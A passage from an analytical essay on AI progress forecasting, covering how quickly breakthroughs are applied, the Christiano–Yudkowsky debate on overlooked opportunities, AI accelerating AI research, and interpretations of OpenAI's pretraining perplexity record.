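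Ruthenis was writing after OpenAI had released o1 and DeepSeek had published its recipe for training on checkable tasks. The failures therefore mean that either those methods had a much larger closure than Ruthenis thought, or the companies have since made a breakthrough that they haven't described. A well-informed observer had several months to study the new method and still greatly underestimated its applications, at least in mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that practitioners can list a method's applications beforehand, although other observers were more optimistic.

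### Are valuable uses left lying about?

In autumn 2021, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, disagreed about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. Part of their dispute was whether large opportunities can go unnoticed.

Christiano thinks it is rare for anyone to get far ahead of everyone else in a big industry. Turning an idea into something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it would be, the more people are already looking for it. The Wright brothers could get ahead because the aircraft industry was tiny and their machine was almost worthless at first. Researchers in a rich and crowded field like machine learning should find each use soon after it becomes possible, so a system that transforms the economy should follow others that are nearly as good.

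Yudkowsky doubts that the world is so thoroughly searched. He argued that Apple could have paid almost anything for a successor with 90 per cent of Steve Jobs's talent, but didn't find one. If such arguments fail even with billions of people to choose from, he sees no reason to trust them for the few AI projects that exist. He thinks a small team with the right idea could make a large jump without any nearly successful predecessors. Richard Ngo, another participant, pointed out that Apple seemed to be doing very well, which makes the example less convincing.

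The history of technology doesn't settle whether AI will see a big jump at the moment it becomes general. One commenter looked up 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them had plausibly seen a big jump at some point. But those judgements were quick and made in hindsight, and a technology is much more likely to see a jump at some point in its history than at one particular moment.

The long neglect of diffusion models, which few people thought would work, is the kind of case Yudkowsky has in mind. The rush to use GPT-5.6 Sol's spare ability at the ARC games, where anyone could see the score, is what Christiano would expect. Christiano's argument therefore seems safest for uses that people can already see and measure, and much less safe for a method that looks unpromising.

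### When AI does the applying

So far people have done most of the routine engineering. If AI agents do it instead, the closure lag should shrink, much as it does in the parallel-search model when every application gets more teams.

Shortening the lag between a breakthrough and its applications would hardly change the date of AGI on its own. If three breakthroughs are missing, each takes five years on average, and the lag is one year, then cutting the lag to a month only reduces the average time to AGI from 16 years to about 15. AI would make a large difference only if it also helped find the breakthroughs. If each breakthrough halved the wait for the next, the waits would average 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and the total, including the one-month lag, would be under nine years.

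A shorter lag between a breakthrough and its obvious applications would make forecasts easier to test. If agents could try every obvious application within weeks, one that was still missing a year later would probably need another idea, unless it depended on clinical trials, construction or other slow inputs.

The closure might also grow if AI makes it routine to connect distant subjects, as people had to do before Gallager's decoding algorithm could be used more widely. If Demski is right about the deductive closure, some of the missing breakthroughs are applications of what people already know, so k is smaller than it looks.

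Greenblatt and Ruthenis disagreed about how much AI could speed up AI research. In early 2025 Greenblatt saw about a 20 per cent chance that, by January 2027, AI would make researchers at a company like OpenAI as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. He thought most of their labour was engineering. By his rough estimate, running 50 copies of a leading model of the time for a quarter of every day would cost about $400,000 a year, no more than companies already pay good researchers. Ruthenis thought research was mainly limited by computing power and good judgement about which experiments to run, so ten times as much engineering might only double its speed.

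TsviBT warns that AI which is brilliant at code but poor at new ideas would speed up research once and then hardly at all, because of a bottleneck like the one that limited software releases.

Google DeepMind has given somewhat different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited an above-trend score by Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International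 reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both accounts could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep up a steady pace. The October account deserves more weight, since it came with measurements and a company has little reason to understate its progress.

### OpenAI's loss record

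In November, OpenAI published better data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's own perplexity record and proposes that companies use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text, and pretraining loss measures its errors. Perplexity is a common form of this measure. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one half on average (strictly, a geometric average) has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

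In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared 13 models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. They fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year at first and 14 per cent a year later. Perplexity fell further in the nine months to November than in the whole earlier period.

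Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pre-training can still improve. The record counts against the steep diminishing returns that Ruthenis expected, but not decisively, because Ruthenis accepted that perplexity would keep falling and doubted that this would make models more useful.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the sudden change, which looks like the effect of a breakthrough or of AI speeding up research, may have a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas, used computing power it had been unable to use before, and trained several larger models in quick succession.

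If gw is right, the burst was delayed closure, not a new breakthrough. The stalled years would also make the earlier line unusually flat. The fall averages roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period since 2022, so the recent pace is about three times the average instead of seven times.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect much of what companies do after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a similar record for Anthropic and makes the same general point about reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve at 52 per cent of the pace of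 the best open models (range 35 to 75 per cent). Roughly half of recent progress among open models may therefore have come from getting more out of a given level of pretraining.

A comparison between companies also favours a mundane explanation for Anthropic's faster recent progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models made a similar shift only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the second speed-up, but nobody credited them for the first, when agents were still poor. Anthropic may have begun using the same training on a large scale a year later than OpenAI, in which case both speed-ups came from one breakthrough.

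These explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If gw is right, OpenAI's perplexity should soon fall more slowly again, because the backlog and the unused computing power will run out. Pachocki thinks that AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, like the one in mathematics. If so, perplexity should keep falling at the recent pace or faster. OpenAI can test these predictions by adding each new model to the record, if it keeps using the same code and reports how much computing power each model took.
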